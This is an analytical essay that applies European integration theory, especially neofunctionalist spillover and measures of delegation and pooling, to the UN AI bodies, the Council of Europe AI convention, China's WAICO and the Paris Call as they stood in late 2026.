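# What European integration theory predicts about building international AI institutions

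## How Europe integrated, and the terms used to describe it

European integration is the process by which a group of European states, six at first and now 27, set up common institutions and gave them authority over matters that each government used to decide alone. It began with coal and steel in the early 1950s and led to the European Union (EU), which has its own legislature, executive and court. Political scientists have argued since the late 1950s about why governments gave up so much authority, and why they did so readily in trade but hardly at all in defence. Their theories are relevant to the newer question of whether Europe's experience shows a route to international rules on artificial intelligence that bind the states that accept them.

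In July 2025, Bayer observed in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* that AI organisations and agreements were multiplying while a binding agreement among the major powers "remains out of sight". People who design AI institutions have mostly used models other than the EU. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents that scholars use. The list includes the UN's civil aviation body, the climate panel IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN, financial standard-setters and arms control treaties, but not the EU. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

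Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 organisations as they stood in 2010 and found that EU members had handed more authority to independent bodies than the members of any other. That is a good reason to study the EU, but it also makes the EU an outlier, and what a group of neighbouring democracies managed may be out of reach for China and the United States.

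### The record from 1950 to 2020

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other countries. He called this "a first step in the federation of Europe" (Schuman 1950, *Declaration by Robert Schuman*). Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Paris, which established the European Coal and Steel Community, on 18 April 1951. The Community came into being in July 1952.

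The six governments' next project was a European Defence Community with a common army. They negotiated it in 1952, but the French National Assembly refused to ratify it on 30 August 1954. A planned political community collapsed as a result, and defence integration stalled for decades.

Governments returned to economic integration and, on 25 March 1957, signed the Treaties of Rome, which created the European Economic Community and an atomic energy community, Euratom. Integration advanced again, from coal and steel to the whole economy, and on firmer terms. The CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, points out that the coal and steel treaty ran for 50 years, while the Rome treaties had no time limit and no procedure for leaving.

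Under the economic treaty, governments were due to start taking some decisions by majority in 1966. France resisted this, and also opposed a plan for financing the common agricultural policy because, according to the CVCE (2004), it feared an increase in the Community's supranational powers. From July 1965 French ministers stayed away from the Council, where the governments decide together. This "empty chair" crisis lasted seven months and ended with the Luxembourg Compromise of 30 January 1966. Official accounts differ on what the governments had agreed. The European Parliament's *The historical development of European integration* (2018) describes a promise to "endeavour" to find solutions acceptable to all when a country's vital interests were at stake, while the Council of the EU's chronology describes unanimity voting in such cases. Under either account, majority voting stalled because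 governments were now unwilling to use it, although the treaty still provided for it. The six still completed the customs union on 1 July 1968, eighteen months early.

The member states revived majority voting twenty years later. In June 1985 the heads of government, who did not normally vote, met in Milan and voted seven to three to open talks on a new treaty. The result was the Single European Act, which the member states signed in February 1986 and which took effect on 1 July 1987. It set 1 January 1993 as the deadline for completing the internal market and extended majority voting to much of the work this required.

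The Maastricht Treaty was signed on 7 February 1992 and took effect on 1 November 1993. It created the European Union and provided for a central bank, but left decisions on foreign policy, policing and justice largely to national governments.

In May and June 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected a treaty that would have given the Union a constitution, and integration stalled again. Governments then put most of the rejected treaty's content into the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect on 1 December 2009. They dropped the constitutional name and the articles on a flag and an anthem. The Lisbon Treaty also included the first general procedure for members to leave the Union.

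Integration advanced during the euro crisis, which grew out of the 2008 financial crash, because governments accepted common controls over banks and budgets that they had earlier refused. Brexit later reversed integration for one country. The United Kingdom, a member since 1973, voted in a 2016 referendum to leave the European Union and did so on 31 January 2020, while the other 27 members stayed.

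Governments resisted integration longest in foreign and security policy. The defence community failed, and between 1960 and 1962 a committee under the French ambassador Christian Fouchet failed twice to draft a political union that all six governments would accept, even though his plan had ruled out federalism from the start. AI is a commercial technology with military uses, so Europe offers two conflicting precedents for it, since governments integrated their economies more readily than their foreign and security policy.

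### Integration, delegation and pooling

Integration here means the process by which states accept a new central authority over matters they used to decide alone. In the classic 1958 definition by Ernst Haas, the founder of the academic field, political actors also come to "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre", and the end result is a new political community (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter 2009). Haas later dropped the shift of loyalties, accepting a colleague's criticism. The definition without it suits AI better, because an inspectorate with real powers over data centres would count as integration even if nobody ever felt loyal to it.

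A supranational body is an institution whose decisions bind member states and whose officials do not take instructions from governments. The High Authority in Schuman's plan had both features. Its decisions would be enforceable in the member countries, and its members would be "independent persons appointed by the governments". Governments can therefore appoint the officials of a supranational body, as long as they do not instruct them. The Council's decisions also bind member states, but it is not supranational by this definition because its ministers speak for their governments.

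States can give up control in two ways. Delegation means giving an independent body the power to decide, enforce or judge. Member states delegated power in the Rome treaties by making the Commission the guardian of the treaties and giving the Communities a single Court of Justice. Pooling means deciding jointly by a vote that no single state can block. Under the Rome voting rule (CVCE, 1997), France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes, so blocking one took six, and even France needed the support of a state larger than Luxembourg to do it.

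Delegation and pooling carry different risks for a government. A body with delegated powers may pursue its own agenda, while pooling means that other states may outvote the government. In practice the two are nearly unrelated. Hooghe and Marks found a correlation of 0.02 across the 72 organisations in the 2014 study. The International Maritime Organization decides by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 does little more than secretarial work. The Andean Community's secretariat, by contrast, drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but the governments keep their vetoes. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation has neither delegation nor pooling.

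The study also finds that organisations with many members tend to pool and delegate more authority, while those with a broad range of tasks delegate more but pool less. If this pattern holds, a worldwide body that deals only with AI would be more likely to have majority voting than a strong secretariat. That is an extrapolation from a cross-section of existing organisations, none of which deals with a technology that two rival powers dominate.

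It is easy to confuse giving a body more to do with giving it more power. Schmitter (2002), in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, treats these as two dimensions of integration, the range of issues that states resolve jointly and the authority of the common institutions over them, and he stresses that they do not always move together. Maastricht widened the Union's tasks without a matching increase in its powers when it added a common foreign and security policy. Börzel (2005) notes that justice and home affairs, which became a Union task in the same period, later came under supranational procedures, whereas foreign and defence policy stayed with the governments. The Single European Act supplies the opposite case. In four fields where the Community was already active, among them the customs tariff and the movement of capital, it replaced unanimity with majority voting, which strengthened the Community's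 powers there without adding to its tasks. (Readers who go to the originals should know that Schmitter calls the range of tasks "scope" and the degree of authority "level", and that Börzel uses the two words the other way round.)

### Four tests of a binding institution

Diplomats call an agreement binding when it creates a legal duty, but a state can accept such a duty while risking very little. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) therefore rates agreements separately on legal obligation, precision, and how far states let third parties apply the rules. These scales yield four separate tests for a proposed AI institution: whether it creates a legal duty, and whether it has independent monitoring, adjudication and sanctions.

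Whether an agreement is legally binding depends first on what the parties intended. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and human rights, is not binding, because the signatories specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. Wording can also weaken a treaty that is binding. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty commits its parties to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", a duty whose breach is hard to prove. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

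Monitoring is independent when someone other than the state concerned determines whether it is keeping the rules. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was legally binding and quite precise, but it gave almost no authority to anyone. Schmitter explains why states hesitate to give up such authority. Governments that do not trust one another to keep an agreement need an independent agent to monitor it, but they are wary of that agent for much the same reasons. In the EU, they responded by dividing monitoring and enforcement among several bodies and withholding the powers to tax and to provide security. Monitoring national rules would be one of the main jobs of the AI agency that Belfield proposes.

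Adjudication means that a third party decides whether a state has broken a rule. Abbott and colleagues rank ways of settling disputes on a scale from plain bargaining, through mediation, non-binding arbitration and binding arbitration, to courts. The European Court of Justice is near the top, partly because private citizens and firms can bring disputes to it through their national courts.

Sanctions are the penalties for breaking a rule. Hardly any international institution has a police force, so sanctions usually take other forms. The World Trade Organization can authorise the injured country to withdraw trade concessions equivalent to the harm it suffered, and international lenders can refuse to lend.

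Even the EU does not pass all four tests in every field. To punish a member for undermining democracy under Article 7 of its founding treaty, every other government must agree, and Hungary and Poland were ready to protect each other. Adjudication did work. In October 2018 the Court suspended a Polish law that had forced judges out of office, and the next month Poland reinstated them. The four tests describe an institution's rules, not whether its members obey them. During the migration crisis of 2015, governments refused to carry out a scheme to relocate 160,000 refugees, even though they had legally committed to it. Hooghe and Marks (2019) report all three episodes in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*.

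Much of this has yet to be designed for AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from past security agreements, leaves for future work most of what distinguishes a binding institution from a declaration: how to verify compliance, which decisions an international body should take, and what should happen to a state that breaks the rules.

### Four families of explanation

Neofunctionalists argue that cooperation in one sector creates pressures and interest groups that extend it to others. Liberal intergovernmentalists see integration as the result of bargains among governments, which pursue interests formed in domestic politics. Postfunctionalists hold that mass politics and national identity can block or reverse integration that would be useful. Geopolitical explanations emphasise the balance of power and the threats and powerful sponsors that push states together.

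Hooghe and Marks (2019) call the theories "partial attempts" to explain a many-sided process, and treat the geopolitical account as an older branch of intergovernmentalism. Each theory focuses on different actors and a different puzzle, so several can be right about the same event. In the migration crisis, governments' bargaining positions explain why they could not agree to share refugees, because the countries that received few had nothing to gain from a deal. Neofunctionalism explains the less visible growth of common border control in the same years, since the existing system had broken down and abandoning passport-free travel would have been costly. Postfunctionalism is needed to explain why even governments that had first welcomed refugees, such as Sweden's, turned restrictive as nationalist parties gained support.

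Hooghe and Marks concede that the theories are flexible enough to "resist decisive falsification", and a theory that can fit any outcome is of little use for predicting what AI diplomacy will produce. The useful cases are those where the theories conflict, such as Brexit. Andrew Moravcsik, the leading liberal intergovernmentalist, argued in 2016 that the referendum would change little, because economic interests decide such matters. This view implied that Britain would leave the Union in name and stay in its single market, but Britain left the single market at the end of 2020.

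## International AI institutions at the end of 2026

As 2026 ends, no international body can inspect an AI developer, find that a state has broken an AI rule, or punish it for doing so. Governments have made four main attempts at common institutions: a pair of United Nations bodies, a Council of Europe treaty, an organisation that China founded in Shanghai, and a declaration that states and companies signed in Paris. The treaty and the Shanghai organisation's founding agreement would create legal duties, but by the latest counts, from October and November, neither had enough ratifications to take effect.

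### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and adopted their terms of reference in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI, roughly as the IPCC does for climate. Under their mandate, the findings must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue is a recurring meeting at which governments, companies and civil society discuss AI governance.

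The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). At the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills in poorer countries, a Global Fund for AI and a scheme for environmental transparency.

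Hickok and colleagues see the two bodies as evidence of growing international convergence on AI governance. They are not neutral, because their own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed such a panel to the UN. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks the UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation. He is right on the four tests. Neither body can create a legal duty, settle a dispute or impose a penalty. The panel's experts do not take instructions from governments, which is half of what makes a body supranational, but they report on the technology, not on whether states keep their promises.

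### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a framework convention meant to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty in its field. States outside Europe can join. GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations, stresses that the convention, unlike earlier declarations, imposes legal obligations on the states that ratify it.

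The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* had not taken effect by late October 2026, more than two years after the first signatures. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry on the convention then listed 21 signatories, the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members, according to DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024). The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, including three from member states.

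Even once in force, the convention would leave governments considerable discretion. Private companies build most advanced AI, and the convention lets each party decide how to deal with them. A party can apply the convention's principles to companies directly, as Norway said it would, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its own AI Act, adopted in June 2024, so ratifying probably added few duties regarding companies that EU law did not already contain. The convention does not cover national defence.

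The convention relies mainly on light monitoring. Each party must report its actions to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, while an authority it chooses oversees compliance at home. Other governments can question a report, but the convention provides no inspectors to check it. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, which puts the treaty near the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' scale for adjudication. The convention gives no role to the Council of Europe's strong court, the European Court of Human Rights, and provides for no sanctions.

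### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will be based. Eight more joined within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists these 37 states by region: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The 37 include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any EU member. Georgia is the only one of them that has also signed the Council of Europe convention.

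By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of WAICO, according to the state news agency report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙 2026). China's legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026) and was the first to do so. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so WAICO may well become a legal body before the Council of Europe convention takes effect.

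Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement sets up a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to act. It decides by consensus, but when consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would form a quorum, and if only those 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. No single state, including China, could block a decision alone.

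WAICO's majority voting is a form of pooling, and the pattern in Hooghe and Marks's older organisations would lead one to expect it alongside a weak secretariat. Members concede less than it appears, because they will be voting on how to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, build skills, coordinate strategies and technical standards, and support joint research and open-source software. The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI. Magliveras thinks it could one day adopt binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but he presents this as a possibility, not as a power that the agreement clearly grants. His account mentions no inspectors, court or penalties. Members can leave with a year's notice.

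He also sees a risk in the low threshold for entry into force. If WAICO had only three members, two would make a quorum, and the organization would be effectively bilateral until others ratified.

The agreement's funding rules are inventive. Members pay annual contributions on a scale modelled on the Universal Postal Union's, but WAICO may also accept funds from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can earn revenue from projects too. WAICO probably attracted 38 states in four months because it mainly offers members benefits, while most international regulators ask them to accept duties.

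Specialists disagree about what China gets in return. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short comments published by the Slovak institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that training officials and setting standards will gradually make China's state-centred approach normal. Veronika Blablová sees WAICO mostly as a way to group together aid and cooperation that China already provided country by country, and thinks it is a mistake to start from rule-making. She expects Chinese norms to spread through Chinese models and infrastructure rather than through documents. The signed text fits her reading better, because it contains much about supply and little about rules.

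### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first published list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

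The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accept responsibility according to their role, which for developers means disclosing the capabilities and known risks of their models and keeping the means to shut them down, including during training. They also promise to share information about serious incidents, such as cyberattacks or a loss of control over an AI system.

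Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They promise to meet the safety standards of national authorities, so any enforcement remains national. On incidents, the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch version calls for urgent results in verification, a word missing from the corresponding sentence of the Canadian version, but neither text specifies who would verify what.

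As a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call fails all four tests. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Unlike the treaties, however, it includes promises to foreign governments from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the world's strongest models. Their own government did not make these promises. The companies' promises may open a channel for information, but the companies can withdraw them at will.

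### Demands for binding oversight

Some of the same governments had asked for much more only weeks earlier. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, over 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the declaration calls for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments, in place of self-regulation by companies. Finland and Norway then signed the Paris Call, which leaves oversight to national authorities. Signing the declaration had required no concessions from these states and had not committed them to rejecting weaker agreements.

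Singapore, which joined the September declaration, went further on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged the General Assembly to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, like the UN's on climate change, is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves detailed obligations to later agreements, so states that cannot yet agree on inspections can still sign it. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to do for AI what the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safety. He asked for rules that give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar appeal for a common legal framework.

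As recently as August, Magliveras had found no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI, so the subject reached the agenda quickly. Discussion is still at an early stage, since Balakrishnan offered an idea to explore but no draft.

Guterres has also argued for binding rules, though for military AI. Hickok and colleagues note his repeated calls for international law to prohibit machines that can kill without human involvement, and his wider warnings that AI must stay under human control. He is stepping down after ten years in office, and his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate, since the Secretary-General cannot compel them to.

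### The United States and China

The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under President Biden, on the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. It also stayed out of WAICO and the Paris Call. Under President Trump, it has objected on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to gain central control over AI.

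The US government accepts controls on AI that it imposes itself. Blablová notes that by mid-2026 it had briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models and had reviewed frontier models before their release. Both measures affect users abroad, who have no say in them. She argues that such rapid policy changes make China look like the steadier partner, which would help WAICO recruit members.

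Talks between the United States and China on AI have produced little so far. Officials held a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In late September 2026, Garekar described the two governments' efforts to set up a dialogue on AI safety as still nascent. Balakrishnan, who had discussed the rivalry in New York that week, thought it was too late to call for a halt because the superpowers were competing and companies had money at stake. He said China believes that it suffered a century of humiliation because it missed an industrial revolution, and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again".

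A dialogue could lead to an agreement, but it is not a negotiation over one. Bayer's July 2025 remark that no binding agreement among the major powers was in sight still holds.

Military AI, which might worry the two governments most, is handled separately. WAICO covers only civilian uses, and the Council of Europe convention excludes defence. Governments have instead discussed autonomous weapons in an expert group under the UN's convention on inhumane weapons, where some want a binding ban on systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. SIPRI notes that governments have also paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023, partly through a series of summits on its responsible use. The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026.

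### Proposals by function

Two papers from 2023 classified possible international AI institutions before most of the real ones existed. Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed the literature and found seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, joint research, and distributing benefits. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four bodies: a commission to assess frontier AI, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Six functions cover most of these ideas, and three years later governments have made much more progress on some than on others.

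Scientific assessment has gone furthest. The UN panel is close to the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, although its scope is wider. They wanted experts to focus on the most advanced systems, but the panel's first report also covered children, human rights and democracy.

Several groups of countries plan to work on AI standards, but they have no common authority. WAICO is to coordinate standards among its members, the signatories of the Paris Call promise to develop them with help from an international network of AI evaluation bodies, and Britain wants to raise them at the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Civil aviation offers a model that needs little coercion. Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), explains that a country may depart from the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards but must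 notify the organisation when it does. Huang adds that being seen to deviate has been enough to make most countries comply. This mechanism requires one recognised set of standards, which AI lacks, and no state that signed the Paris Call was on WAICO's list of members in August.

Most designs, including Belfield's, borrow inspection from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff visit sites, verify facility designs and take environmental samples. Huang wants a common facility for evaluating frontier models, under a treaty with binding standards and means of settling disputes. He published this design, which he calls WAICO, eight days after the Shanghai signing, but the body that 29 states had just agreed to has none of these powers.

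Limits on development would require still deeper integration, with the furthest-reaching proposals being draft treaties to halt work on superintelligence. None of the four existing attempts sets an international limit on what a developer may build. The closest is the promise in the Paris Call to keep shutdown mechanisms, but the developer decides when to use them.

Joint development means building AI together, usually on the model of CERN, whose member states contribute according to national income. The safety project proposed by Ho and colleagues is one version. Huang proposes another, a consortium to share compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on). WAICO may support joint research, but it has no common laboratory.

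Benefit sharing has advanced faster than the literature of 2023 might have suggested, mostly at China's initiative. WAICO makes it a central task, and Xi has promised developing countries training, cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Guterres's Global Fund for AI has a similar purpose. Huang proposes a technology fund with mandatory contributions from advanced states. The proposals of 2023 often made access to the technology conditional on accepting safety rules. China is offering benefits through WAICO, but the agreement does not require safety commitments in return.

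Governments have therefore built the most institutions in areas where they had to give up the least authority. The table applies the four tests to the existing bodies, with membership as of October and November 2026.

| Body | Members | Legal force | Monitoring | Adjudication | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 independent experts; Dialogue open to all UN members | None | Of the technology, not of states | None | None |
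| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU ratified | Treaty, not in force | Parties' own reports | Negotiation | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Treaty, needs three ratifications; China's was the first | No inspectorate | No court | None reported |
| Paris Call | Nine states, nine companies | Voluntary | Companies' disclosures; outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None | None |

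## Neofunctionalism and the prediction of spillover

The AI institutions that exist at the end of 2026 have few powers, but a neofunctionalist would not dismiss them for that reason. The theory's founders cared less about how much power a common institution starts with than about whether that power is enough to finish its first task. If it is not, and enough people have come to depend on the task, neofunctionalists expect governments to give the institution more power.

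### From Mitrany to Haas

Neofunctionalism grew out of functionalism, which David Mitrany set out in 1943. *Transformations in World Politics*, a survey of Haas's work by Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), recounts that Mitrany believed a growing system of specialised international organisations, each run by experts, could transform world politics. Each organisation's task would determine its form and scope, and it would not have to be limited to one region.

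Ernst Haas kept Mitrany's practical starting point but made the theory more political. He argued that technical need matters because it gives particular people a reason to act. Firms, unions and parties press for a common policy when they expect to gain from it, and the officials of the common body want it to succeed and grow. Haas also limited his theory to regions and studied elite attitudes, whereas Mitrany had stressed popular support. On this view, a shared need to know whether an AI model is dangerous would lead to an inspectorate only if some organised group wanted inspectors and could press governments for them.

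In 1958 Haas wrote that integrating one sector "begets its own impetus toward extension to the entire economy". Leon Lindberg, who studied the European Economic Community (EEC) in its first years, defined spillover more formally in 1963. Governments act for some purpose and then find that "the original goal can be assured only by taking further actions", which in turn lead to others. Rosamond (2005) quotes both passages in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*.

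The argument is strong because it assumes little. Governments need not want a federation, or even agree on why they are cooperating. In his part of *International Integration*, an encyclopaedia article by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, Haas thought it enough that each participant tries "to get the most out of" the first common policy. People also make decisions under deadlines and without knowing where those decisions will lead. A government that would never have agreed to a powerful central body may therefore accept every step that builds one, because by then refusing would mean losing something it already has.

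### Three kinds of spillover

Spillover can be functional, political or cultivated. Haas and Lindberg described all three, but Niemann and Schmitter, in *Neofunctionalism*, trace the terms "political" and "cultivated" spillover to a later author, writing in 1991.

Functional spillover begins with a practical failure. A common market in coal and steel cannot work properly if railways charge more for carrying foreign coal than domestic coal, so its administrators need common transport rules too. The actors are mostly national officials and firms in the sector who want the existing arrangement to work. Haas observed that civil servants speaking for the six governments kept having to "harmonise" their policies for this reason, whether or not they cared about European unity. Hooghe and Marks describe a similar logic in the euro crisis, when flaws in the currency union pushed governments into a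 banking union.

Such a need can go unmet for years. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) reports that in the 1950s, discriminatory rail rates continued to give local steel producers a hidden subsidy, and governments rejected a proposal for a transport community.

Political spillover starts when interest groups and parties notice that a common body now takes decisions that affect them, and form associations across borders to influence it. Those who find that it serves them better than their own government does then press that government to give the common body more authority. Parties will also want to control a common body run by technocrats, and a larger arena may let them pass programmes that are blocked at home. Haas expected this to attract socialists who wanted a welfare state as much as liberals who wanted free trade. Lindberg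 paid more attention to national civil servants. EEC working groups brought thousands of them into regular contact with one another and with the Commission, and he thought they would get used to looking for common solutions.

Cultivated spillover comes from the common body's officials, who want more powers. When governments are deadlocked, the officials can propose a deal in which each government concedes something in one field and gains something in a related one. Haas called this "upgrading common interests", and contrasted it with bargains that go no further than the least willing government will accept. The compromise usually enlarges the common body's task. Officials also court civil servants and interest groups in the member states, who can then argue for the proposal at home. Rosamond cautions that cultivated spillover is less prominent in the early texts than later writers suppose.

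Haas also saw pressure on governments outside the group. Those that had not joined the EEC found it hard to stay out, and Britain, Denmark, Norway and Ireland were seeking membership by 1962. Ruggie and colleagues nevertheless count the admission of new members among the things neofunctionalism cannot explain. Haas identified the pressure to join but not when it would be strong enough to bring outsiders in. This omission is serious for AI, because the United States or China, or both, would probably start outside any ambitious scheme.

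### How attitudes to the Coal and Steel Community changed

*The Uniting of Europe* (Haas, 1958) uses the European Coal and Steel Community as its test case. According to its table of contents, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, Haas compared the positions of political parties, trade associations and trade unions in 1952, when the Community began work, with their positions in 1957. He drew his evidence from the public record and interviews.

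He concluded that membership had changed how interest groups, and later governments, saw their own interests. Groups that expected the new institutions to deliver what they wanted came to support more integration and were organising across borders to get it. Among the parties, the German Social Democrats changed sides most visibly. They had opposed the coal and steel treaty, but in July 1957 they voted for the Rome treaties. It is hard to tell how much experience of the Community contributed to this change, because the party had its own domestic reasons to reconsider and had never been united on Europe.

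Kriesberg (1960), in *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan*, interviewed 30 German union and business leaders in the coal and steel industries in 1956 and 1957, for one to four hours each. Of the eleven union leaders whose views he could classify, eight had first opposed the Community but now supported it, and three had supported it throughout. The sixteen business leaders were less enthusiastic than one might expect from Haas's theory. Eight remained favourable and two remained opposed, but five had become more critical and only one more positive.

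Kriesberg traces the difference to what each side had gained. Union leaders remembered that the High Authority's first act had been to pay for miners' housing. Its studies showed that German workers had a lower standard of living than workers in most other member countries, which helped the unions in wage bargaining. Its Consultative Committee also gave the unions a say in economic policy at the international level for the first time. Employers had mainly wanted to be rid of restrictions such as the occupation authorities' limits on steel production. Once those were gone, they experienced the High Authority as forms, reports and supervision. Many of them still favoured European unity but did not want another institution with such a powerful executive.

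His numbers are small, but his findings improve on the theory. Experience of a common body did change people's views, as Haas argued, but it won over those who needed the body's continued services and irritated many of those the body supervised. AI developers would be supervised, as the employers were. The likelier supporters of a stronger AI body are the businesses that buy AI systems, the insurers that cover them and the laboratories that test them, all of which would have a continuing use for it.

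Kriesberg also found that the people most involved in the Community's committees tended to view the Community most favourably. National union leaders took part more than local ones and were more favourable, and their unions had not chosen them for their views on Europe. This supports Lindberg's idea that contact changes people's minds, at least among the few who have it.

Alter and Steinberg, who studied the Coal and Steel Community over its full fifty years, call it "mainly a paper tiger" that did little to change how coal and steel were governed. When the common market opened in 1953, there were no tariffs or quotas left to abolish, and governments went on aiding their own steel firms, often against the rules. In 1959 the High Authority asked for powers to deal with a glut of coal, and France, West Germany and Italy refused. The Commission did manage the steel industry during the slump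 of the 1980s, but governments would not let it do so again in the recession of the early 1990s, even though firms in several countries asked for help. Alter and Steinberg conclude that there was "no constituency for integration per se", only people for or against particular policies.

Haas might have accepted that last point, since he never claimed that integration required people to believe in it. But his theory depends on support for one policy turning into support for the next, which did not happen in steel. His account of changing attitudes is stronger than his account of their consequences.

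### Which tasks expand

Haas thought that some tasks expand by nature and others are easy to confine. His encyclopaedia article describes the ideal task for spillover as one that meets three conditions. It is closely related to welfare, so that people's livelihoods depend on it. It is highly specific at the start, like cutting import quotas by fixed percentages over fixed periods. And even this limited first step is impossible to complete without new powers.

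A task can be specific and still not lead to further integration. Haas's examples of trivial tasks were standard railway wagons and uniform road signs, which countries can agree on without affecting anyone's income or political plans. He also observed that cooperation on defence and armaments had spread less readily than common markets, and that work on human rights had so far led to little integration. The last observation is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a human rights treaty.

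Haas also warned about what governments may learn when a common body grows in ways they did not intend. They may decide that they like the result and pursue it deliberately, or they may conclude that their original aim was a mistake and retreat from it. He saw little reason to think the second reaction less likely, and he described the tendencies behind spillover as "of extreme fragility".

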